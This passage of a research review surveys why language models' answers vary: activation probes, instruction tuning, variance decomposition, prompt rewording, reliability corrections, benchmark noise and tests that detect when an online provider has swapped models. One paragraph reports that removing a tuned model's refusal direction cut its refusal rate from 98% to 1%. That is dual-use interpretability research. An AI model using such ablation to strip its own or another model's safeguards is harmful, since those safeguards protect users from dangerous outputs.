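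That check intervened on the prompt, but nobody edited the activations that the probe reads to see whether the answers became more or less varied. The link between activations and entropy is therefore still a correlation. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) goes further by predicting how the activations during an answer will be distributed across repeated samples, but it doesn't intervene on them either.

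The weights, prompt and decoding settings determine the distribution of answers before any sampling, so the model's calculation should contain information about that distribution. Probe results show that a simple formula can recover part of this information from one step of the calculation.

### What changes inside a model during instruction tuning

Refusal is the clearest example of a mechanism that instruction tuning changes. Du and colleagues defined a model's refusal direction as the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 98% of 100 harmful requests, but only 1% after they removed its own refusal direction from its activations. Removing the base model's direction instead lowered the rate only to 95%, so the tuned model's refusals depend on something that the base model's direction doesn't capture.

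Another version of the same base model, trained with SFT but no preference training, refused 99% of the harmful requests, so a model can learn to refuse very consistently from example answers alone. By contrast, the direction that separates true statements from false ones barely changed. Adding the base model's direction to the tuned models flipped their judgements of "true" and "false" about as well as adding their own did.

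Other comparisons are descriptive. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares activation patterns in a base model and its chat version and identifies some that are specific to the chat model. Several respond to requests the chat model refuses, false claims by the user or missing information. *MENTIS* (2026) measures how far instruction tuning rotates a model's internal directions and finds larger rotations in contexts with lower entropy. The correlation was −0.39 in a Mistral model but only −0.16 in an OLMo model, and the paper explicitly does not claim that entropy controls the rotation.

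Changing the weights gives stronger evidence. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored the pretrained weights in selected layers of a tuned model and recovered some of the lost variety, so part of the narrowing comes from those layers. This is consistent with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that Olmo 3's answers mostly stayed alike without written reasoning.

The internal explanation for answers that change with rewording is less clear-cut. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) examined 60 cases per model in which a harmless rewording had flipped the answer. Copying activations between the two versions of the question restored the original answer in 43 cases for Llama 3 8B, 3 for Mistral 7B and none for Qwen2.5 7B. Intervening on one type of component within Qwen's layers did restore it in 29 of the 60 cases, so the first method's failure doesn't mean that the cause can't be found. In Mistral,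 the difference between the two versions grew from layer to layer when the answer flipped and stayed small when it didn't.

### Whether labellers leave a recognisable trace

The experiment closest to labellers' choices is in *Alignment is Localized* (2025). It copies one layer's activations between a base model and a preference-tuned one, then measures

Δ = ln p(preferred answer) − ln p(rejected answer)

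where human annotators had chosen the preferred answer. On the seat question, Δ would be 0.41 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and 3.89 for 0.98 and 0.02. If copying a single layer raised Δ from the first value to the second, that layer would carry most of the sharpening.

This is a real intervention, but the human choices are used only to measure its effect. Supervised fine-tuning on confident answers that happened to match the annotators' preferences would widen the same gap. A large effect in one layer would show where the tuned model favours the preferred answer, but not whether it learned to do so from comparisons, a reward model or examples.

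Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor on story writing in a published set of checkpoints, after SFT and again after two kinds of preference training. SFT lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35. It then fell to 2.17 with DPO, which has no separate reward model, and also to 2.17 with PPO, an RL algorithm that normally uses one. In that recipe, the extra narrowing evidently didn't require a reward model. But this is one recipe and one task, and the branching factor doesn't measure contradictions.

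Researchers would have to train several copies of one SFT checkpoint on the same pairs of answers, with different labels, to trace a difference in activations to the labellers. Liu, Xu and colleagues varied the labels in this way by mixing Democratic and Republican survey answers, but they measured only the models' outputs. Swapping activations between such copies could show which internal changes depend on the labellers' preferences and which occur regardless.

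## Statistical methods for separating the causes

If researchers trained several copies of a model on different labels, each with its own training seed, the copies' answers would vary because of the labels, the seeds and random sampling. Statistical methods can divide the total variation among these sources if the experiment includes several sets of labels, several seeds for each set, and several answers from each copy. The resulting shares are easy to misread, as a small example shows.

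### Four retrained models and one question

Suppose developers train four models by the same recipe with different training seeds, then ask each one many times whether it is rude to recline a plane seat. Count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. If a model says "yes" with probability p, its answers have variance p(1 − p). The law of total variance divides the variance of all the pooled answers into two parts:

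total variance = average variance within models + variance of the models' "yes" rates

| Model | "Yes" rate | Variance within the model | Squared distance from the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0225 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.0225 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.0125 |

The pooled answers have a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, the sum of 0.175 within models and 0.0125 between models. For yes/no answers, the chance that two answers disagree is twice the variance. Two answers from the same model therefore disagree 35% of the time on average, and two from the whole pool disagree 37.5% of the time, so retraining adds little to the inconsistency that each model already has.

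Now suppose the four rates are 1, 1, 0 and 1. The average is still 0.75 and the total variance is still 0.1875, but all of the variance is between the models. A user of any one model would get the same answer every time. A researcher who pooled the answers without recording which model gave them could not distinguish the two cases.

Researchers have to estimate each model's true rate, p, from a sample of answers. With 20 answers per model, the error in each estimate has a variance of p(1 − p)/20. Averaged over the four models in the table, this adds about 0.175/20 = 0.009 to the measured variance between models, whose true value is only 0.0125. Even four models with identical rates of 0.75 would show a variance of about 0.009. Researchers can subtract the expected error variance from the measured variance, or reduce the error variance to under 0.001 by collecting 200 answers per model.

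More answers don't make up for having only four models. If the rates of retrained models follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the variance between them runs from about a third to 14 times the estimate.

The variance within models, 0.175, depends on training as well as decoding. If further training moved all four models to a "yes" rate of 0.98, it would fall to about 0.02 at the same temperature. The variance between models, 0.0125, captures only the effects of training that change with the training seed. If labellers' preferences push every model towards "yes" by the same amount, they add nothing to this variance, however strong the push is.

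### Dividing variance among several sources

Most studies vary more than one thing. A mixed-effects model handles this by giving each source its own term:

score = overall average + model + prompt + (model × prompt) + remainder

Every term after the average is a random deviation with a mean of zero, and software estimates how much each one varies. The model × prompt interaction term covers cases where a prompt affects some models more than others. The remainder is the variation among repeated answers from one model to one prompt.

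Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues fitted this equation in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They gave 12 models ten prompts that asked for uses of a plastic bottle and collected 100 answers from each model to each prompt. A program counted the ideas and rated their originality.

| Source | Share of variance in originality | Share of variance in number of ideas |
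|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model × prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated answers | 10.56% | 33.70% |

Grok 4.1's originality ranking is an example of an interaction, since it was first when the prompt called the model the most creative person on the planet but as low as eleventh with other prompts.

The 10.56% for originality would probably be higher for single ideas. Each answer's originality score was the mean over its ideas, about 48 on average, so much of the chance variation cancelled out. The number of ideas isn't averaged in this way, which may be one reason repeated answers account for a third of its variance.

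The model row reflects differences in settings as well as training. Each model ran at its provider's default settings, so differences in temperature and hidden instructions count as differences between models. Haase and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder includes not only random sampling but also the effects of changes in server load and any unannounced version change during the study.

The prompt row is a poor measure of variation from rewording, because several of the prompts asked for different things, such as avoiding obvious ideas. The four prompts with only small changes, including a paraphrase and one with spelling mistakes, produced answers about as original as those from the basic prompt.

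### How much a new wording changes the answer

To measure how much rewording changes a model's answers, researchers have to keep the question's meaning fixed and compare the effect of changing the wording with the effect of changing the sampling seed. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) did this with ten questions from international values surveys. Other researchers have used answers to such questions to place models on a "cultural map" alongside countries.

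For each of 12 models and each question, they measured the standard deviation of the answers over ten sampling seeds, and again over 30 versions of the instructions that came before the question. The versions varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. They then compared this noise with the spread between models:

noise ratio = (seed deviation + wording deviation) / deviation between models

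The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 valid model-question pairs. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

The count of 49 is probably too high because Nguyen and Ahmad add the seed and wording deviations together. They describe this as conservative, but it makes a model more likely to fail the test. Suppose both deviations are 0.6 and the deviation between models is 1. Adding them gives a ratio of 1.2, but independent sources of noise combine to √(0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.85. A combative tone may also change more than a question's wording, since it can signal what kind of answer the speaker wants.

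The method separates the effects of seed and wording more cleanly for some models than for others. The open models answered the 30 versions at temperature zero, so their wording deviation contains no sampling noise. OpenAI's models answered at their default temperature, so their wording deviation includes sampling noise, which the ratio then counts twice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a seed deviation of zero on every question only because its provider offers no seed setting and the researchers ran it with deterministic settings.

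Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, avoided sampling noise by taking the option letter with the highest score as the model's answer. They gave 15 instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions with four wordings of the instructions and four orders of the options, with and without two solved examples in the prompt. For every model, at most 65% of the apparent differences in difficulty between questions would reappear with another version of the prompt. The remaining 35% or more came from how well particular prompts suited particular questions, although this figure combines the effects of wording, option order and the solved examples.

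Averaging over prompts can hide a real difference. On a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt had no solved examples, but lost by 16.6 points when it had two. Averaging these results gives Qwen a 6.4-point lead, which isn't accurate for either prompt. Li and Ni therefore average over a feature of the experiment only if its settings are interchangeable and aren't named in the reported result. By this rule, a study of the seat question could average over sampling seeds and paraphrases but should report each temperature separately.

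A new wording may also hint at who is asking. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, signalled a user's race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. The users asked for medical, salary or legal advice, and the right advice didn't depend on race. For each request, the researchers measured how much the cue shifted the model's average answer compared with no cue. They then correlated these shifts across requests.

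Different kinds of cue for the same racial group produced shifts with an average correlation of only 0.66, while the same kind of cue produced nearly identical shifts for Black and White users, with a correlation of 0.98. The answers therefore depended more on the kind of cue than on the race it conveyed.

The design probably raises the second figure. Names came in a short note about the user, which the no-cue prompts lacked, so any effect of the note itself would be the same for both groups. The researchers also subtracted the same no-cue answers from both sets, and any sampling error in those answers would make the shifts look more alike.

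Noise can also lower a correlation. Shifts from dialect had an average correlation of 0.49 with shifts from other cues, but each request had only one dialect version, compared with 200 names from each list. The correlation may therefore be low partly because the dialect shifts were measured less precisely.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

Charles Spearman published a correction for this problem in 1904:

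corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that would reappear if someone repeated it. If the dialect shifts had a reliability of 0.5 and the name shifts a reliability of 1, correcting for reliability would raise the observed correlation from 0.49 to 0.69. But the correction assumes that the errors in the two measurements are independent, and they aren't, because both shifts use the same no-cue answers.

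The meaning of reliability depends on what the researcher repeats. If they only sample new answers from one model, a quirk caused by its training seed will persist across the samples and count as signal. If they retrain the model for every repeat, the quirk counts as noise, and the error term includes variation from both the training seed and sampling. A correlation between two models that has been corrected for unreliability can therefore describe either those particular models or their training recipes.

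Dividing by an uncertain number can give impossible results. With an observed correlation of 0.3 and estimated reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the formula gives a corrected correlation of 3, although no correlation can exceed 1. Li and Ni had this problem when they correlated two scores for how hard each training image was for image classifiers to learn. They used two training seeds and about 500 images in each of 100 categories. In 70 categories the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1, and the largest was about 24,000.

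Estimating the reliabilities from separate training runs doesn't solve the problem. Li and Ni proved that under mild conditions the correction still has an infinite expected squared error, because the estimated reliability can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Their alternative corrects a correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, then divides by the upper end of each reliability's plausible range. In simulations with 500 items, this cut the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With low reliability and 50 items or fewer, it made no correction in 84% to 94% of runs. The same may well happen in a comparison of a few dozen bias scores from models with three training seeds.

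Shared errors, by contrast, can make two scores seem more closely related than they are. When both image scores came from the same training run, their errors had a correlation of 0.28. Li and Ni therefore took each score from a different run and then applied their correction, which raised the correlation between the scores from 0.64 to 0.88.

### Noise in benchmark scores

Researchers often judge a model by its score on many questions, and that score can change by chance too. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the law of total variance with questions in place of models. Data noise is the variance that arises because some questions are easier for the model than others. Prediction noise is the variance of repeated answers to the same question, averaged over all questions.

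A model that gets every question right half of the time and a model that always gets the same half of the questions right and the rest wrong both score 50% on average. For both, the correctness of a single answer to a random question has a variance of 0.25. The first model's variance is all prediction noise, and two answers to the same question differ in correctness half of the time, whereas the second model's variance is all data noise, and repeated answers to a question never differ in correctness.

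Temperature can shift variance between data noise and prediction noise. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, but the total was about the same. The usual error bar on a benchmark score reflects the total, so it can stay the same while a model becomes much less consistent.

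Wang notes that prediction noise can come not only from decoding randomness but also from prompt formatting, the answer-extraction method and the training seed, if these change between runs. Combining all these sources is harmless when the only aim is to put an error bar on a score, but the variation cannot then be attributed to decoding.

The training seed also violates the assumption that errors on different questions are independent, because one seed can make a model better or worse at many questions at once. With a separate random draw for each question, the errors are independent and partly cancel in the average. For 100 questions with a variance of 0.25 each, the standard deviation of the score is then 5 percentage points. If the seed's effects on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to 16.5 points.

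When errors are independent, the results for each question give a more precise estimate of prediction noise than total scores do. In Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 questions, the estimate from individual results had about 1/500 of the variance of the estimate from the five total scores. This method isn't valid for training seeds, so researchers have to retrain the model enough times to see how much the total score varies.

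### Separating consistent errors from inconsistent ones

Variance alone doesn't show whether a model is consistently right or consistently wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard division of a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error.

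Suppose the correct answer to a factual question is "yes" and a model gives it with probability 0.6. The expected squared error is 0.4, of which 0.16 is bias² and 0.24 is variance. Incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, is therefore 0.6. If the probability is 0.98, the error is 0.02 and the variance is 0.0196, so incoherence rises to 0.98. A model that almost always answers correctly can have a much higher incoherence than one that contradicts itself nearly half the time, because incoherence does not measure how often answers disagree.

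Hägele and colleagues sampled at least 30 answers per question from several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. For their main results, they divided error in the same way but calculated it with a different formula. Incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning. For a single question, it was also higher among the longer answers than the shorter ones, although accuracy was similar.

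This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistent mistakes. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly. A model may instead reason for longer in some runs because it is already stuck.

On the multiple-choice tests, the variance term also combines the randomness of sampling with the effect of changing the prompt, because each sample came with a new random set of worked examples. The researchers tested fixed models without retraining them, so if the training seed made a model choose the same wrong answer every time, the error would count as bias, whereas a study that retrained the model would count it as variance.

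The method needs a correct answer, so it doesn't apply to the seat question. On open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues measured only how much the answers varied in meaning.

### Testing whether an online model has changed

All of these methods assume the researcher knows when the weights change, but users of an online service usually don't. If a chatbot answered "yes" 60 times out of 100 last month and 80 times out of 100 this month, its provider may have replaced the model, or the difference may be due to chance.

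Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test. The tester collects one set of answers from a trusted copy of the model, or from the service at an earlier date, and another from the service now. They then calculate

distance = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

With a fixed list of possible answers, similarity can be set to 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. The distance is then the sum of the squared differences between the answer frequencies, as *AgentProv* (2026) explains for a similar test. In the seat example, the distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

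To test whether a distance of 0.08 could arise by chance, the tester pools all 200 answers, splits them at random into two sets of 100, and repeats the split thousands of times. About 0.3% of the splits give a distance of at least 0.08, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Two long replies rarely match exactly, so Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions where two replies have the same token. They used this measure to test for compressed weights and watermarks (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-written). With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It was much worse at detecting a switch to the 16-bit version of a model.

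They then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. The test gives false alarms 5% of the time, which would account for one or two failures, so most of the 11 probably did return different answers from those that Meta's published weights produce.

Newer tests need fewer requests or detect smaller changes. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) request only one answer per prompt from the service. They sample many answers from the trusted model, which they run themselves, and rank the service's answer among them by how unusual its tokens are. If the two models match, the ranks over many prompts spread evenly from lowest to highest. The prompts can be ordinary questions, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognise the test.

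*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the token probabilities that some services return to detect changes in a model. The researchers send the single letter "x" repeatedly and compare the average log-probability of each possible next token between two dates. They average because numerical noise changes the values even when the model stays the same. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and over more than four months it found 37 suspected changes among 189 services. However, only about a quarter of the services the researchers could reach provide these probabilities.

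*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, describes a method for services that return only text. The method searches for prompts where the top two tokens are nearly tied, because near temperature zero a tiny change in the scores can determine which one is chosen. If two tokens have equal scores and one score rises by 0.01, that token's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.5025 at a temperature of 1, but to above 0.9999 at a temperature of 0.001.

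The researchers monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One coincided with a public notice that the provider had redirected requests for Mistral-7B to a different model. The test is sensitive enough that it also reacts to hardware or software changes that don't alter the weights.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test for model substitution by asking for a random number, letter or colour. Models choose unevenly and have different favourites, so five such questions and 250 requests were enough to detect most substitutions among 16 recent models. But a changed system prompt or decoding setting could also make an unchanged model fail the test.

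None of these tests identifies the cause of a difference, because the weights, instructions, settings and hardware all affect the answer distributions being compared. A tester with access to the model can rule out random draws as the cause by reusing the sampling seed, as *DiFR* does. Passing a test doesn't prove that nothing changed, since a small change may take more requests to detect.

A researcher comparing prompt wordings on a live service can alternate them instead of testing one on Monday and another on Friday. A provider's update during the study would then affect all the wordings about equally, which reduces the risk of mistaking its effect for an effect of wording.

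### A crossed design for five causes

Researchers would have to control the training themselves to separate the effects of labellers, reward models and decoding. In a crossed design, they would test every combination of settings for these causes. Liu, Xu and colleagues varied the opinions in the training data, and Eisenstein and colleagues varied the reward-model seed, but neither experiment crossed the two.

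A full experiment could start from one SFT checkpoint and one set of answer pairs. Two groups of labellers, such as younger and older people, would judge every pair. The researchers would randomly split each group in half, giving four sets of labels. They would train five reward models on each set with different seeds, then run RL three times with each reward model, producing 60 chat models. If each model answered 50 contested questions in ten wordings, 20 times per wording, the experiment would yield 600,000 answers.

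| Cause | What to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller group | Models trained on the two groups' labels | Answer pairs, reward-model seeds, training seeds |
| Reward-model seed | Models whose reward models differ only in seed | Labels, training seeds |
| Training seed | Models trained with one reward model | Labels, reward model |
| Wording | One model's "yes" rates for different wordings | Weights, decoding settings |
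| Sampling seed | One model's repeated answers to one prompt | Weights, prompt, decoding settings |

The random halves control for labelling noise. If models trained on labels from two halves of the younger group differ as much as models trained on labels from the younger and older groups, the experiment provides no evidence that the groups' opinions matter. Repeating some answers with the same sampling seed would show how much numerical noise contributes.

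Researchers should analyse each question separately before averaging. If training on the older group's labels shifts the model's answers towards "yes" on half of the questions and equally towards "no" on the other half, the average "yes" rate will not change.

### Which interactions matter

Suppose one model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 to one wording of the seat question and 0.1 to another, while a second model does the reverse. Each model and each wording then averages 0.5, so an analysis without an interaction term would show no effect of either. But the total variance is 0.25, of which the interaction between model and wording accounts for 0.16 and random sampling for 0.09.

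An interaction between labeller group and wording, where a rewording changes the answers of models trained on one group's labels more than those of models trained on the other's, would be the clearest sign that labellers teach a model to be sensitive to phrasing. If all the models react to a rewording in the same way, the cause is more likely the SFT checkpoint they share or an effect common to both groups' labels.

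The interaction between the reward model and the training seed also matters, because the seed should have the most effect when a reward model scores two verdicts almost equally and hardly any when it scores one much higher. Averaging over all reward models could make the seed look mildly important everywhere, when it actually determines the verdict only for some of them and has no effect for the rest.

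Labeller group and reward-model seed may interact for a similar reason. If a group is evenly split on a question, small differences between reward models trained on its labels could reverse the language model's answer. This is less likely if the group is nearly unanimous.

To learn why a model's answers vary as much as they do, the researchers would also calculate how often two answers from the same model disagree and treat that rate as the outcome. Twenty answers form 190 pairs, and the share of pairs that disagree is an unbiased estimate of this rate. Comparing it with the rate for the SFT checkpoint would show how much variety RL removed or added. Comparing the rates of models trained on different label sets would show whether disagreement among labellers makes a model less consistent.

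The experiment must also vary β, the strength of the KL penalty, because in theory β determines whether a given split among labellers produces a model with varied answers or a nearly deterministic one. With a single value of β, researchers could conclude that labellers matter a great deal for consistency or hardly at all, depending on the value chosen. Sampling from every model at two temperatures would take much less compute than varying β, since it requires no further training.

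### Why each cause needs its own repeats

More sampled answers can't replace more training runs. For a single question, the error in comparing the two labeller groups is roughly proportional to

V(group × reward seed)/R + V(group × training seed)/T + V(group × wording)/W + V(sampling)/(R·T·W·S)

Each V is the variance from one source. R is the number of reward-model seeds, T the number of training seeds, W the number of wordings and S the number of answers per prompt. The formula leaves out labelling noise and interactions among more than two causes.

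The number of answers appears only in the last term. Suppose the variance from sampling is 0.2 and the variance from the interaction between group and reward seed is 0.02. With one reward model per group, one training run, ten wordings and 1,000 answers to each wording, the sampling term falls to 0.00002, but the 0.02 from the interaction remains. Using five reward-model seeds per group would reduce it to 0.004.

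Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that when a single language model judges a benchmark's answers, adding questions can't average out that judge's preference for particular systems. However many questions were added to MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the reliability of one judge's scores could not exceed 0.60 when Anand considered a mixed panel of nine judges, or 0.80 with only the six current ones.

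Each combination of model and wording also needs repeated runs. With only one answer, an unexpected "yes" could mean that the wording affects that model differently from the others, or it could be chance. Anand used three runs per combination for this reason, but at first 99.8% of the repeats were identical copies because the service had stored the earlier responses and sent them again. The judges looked perfectly consistent until Anand compared the responses' identification codes.
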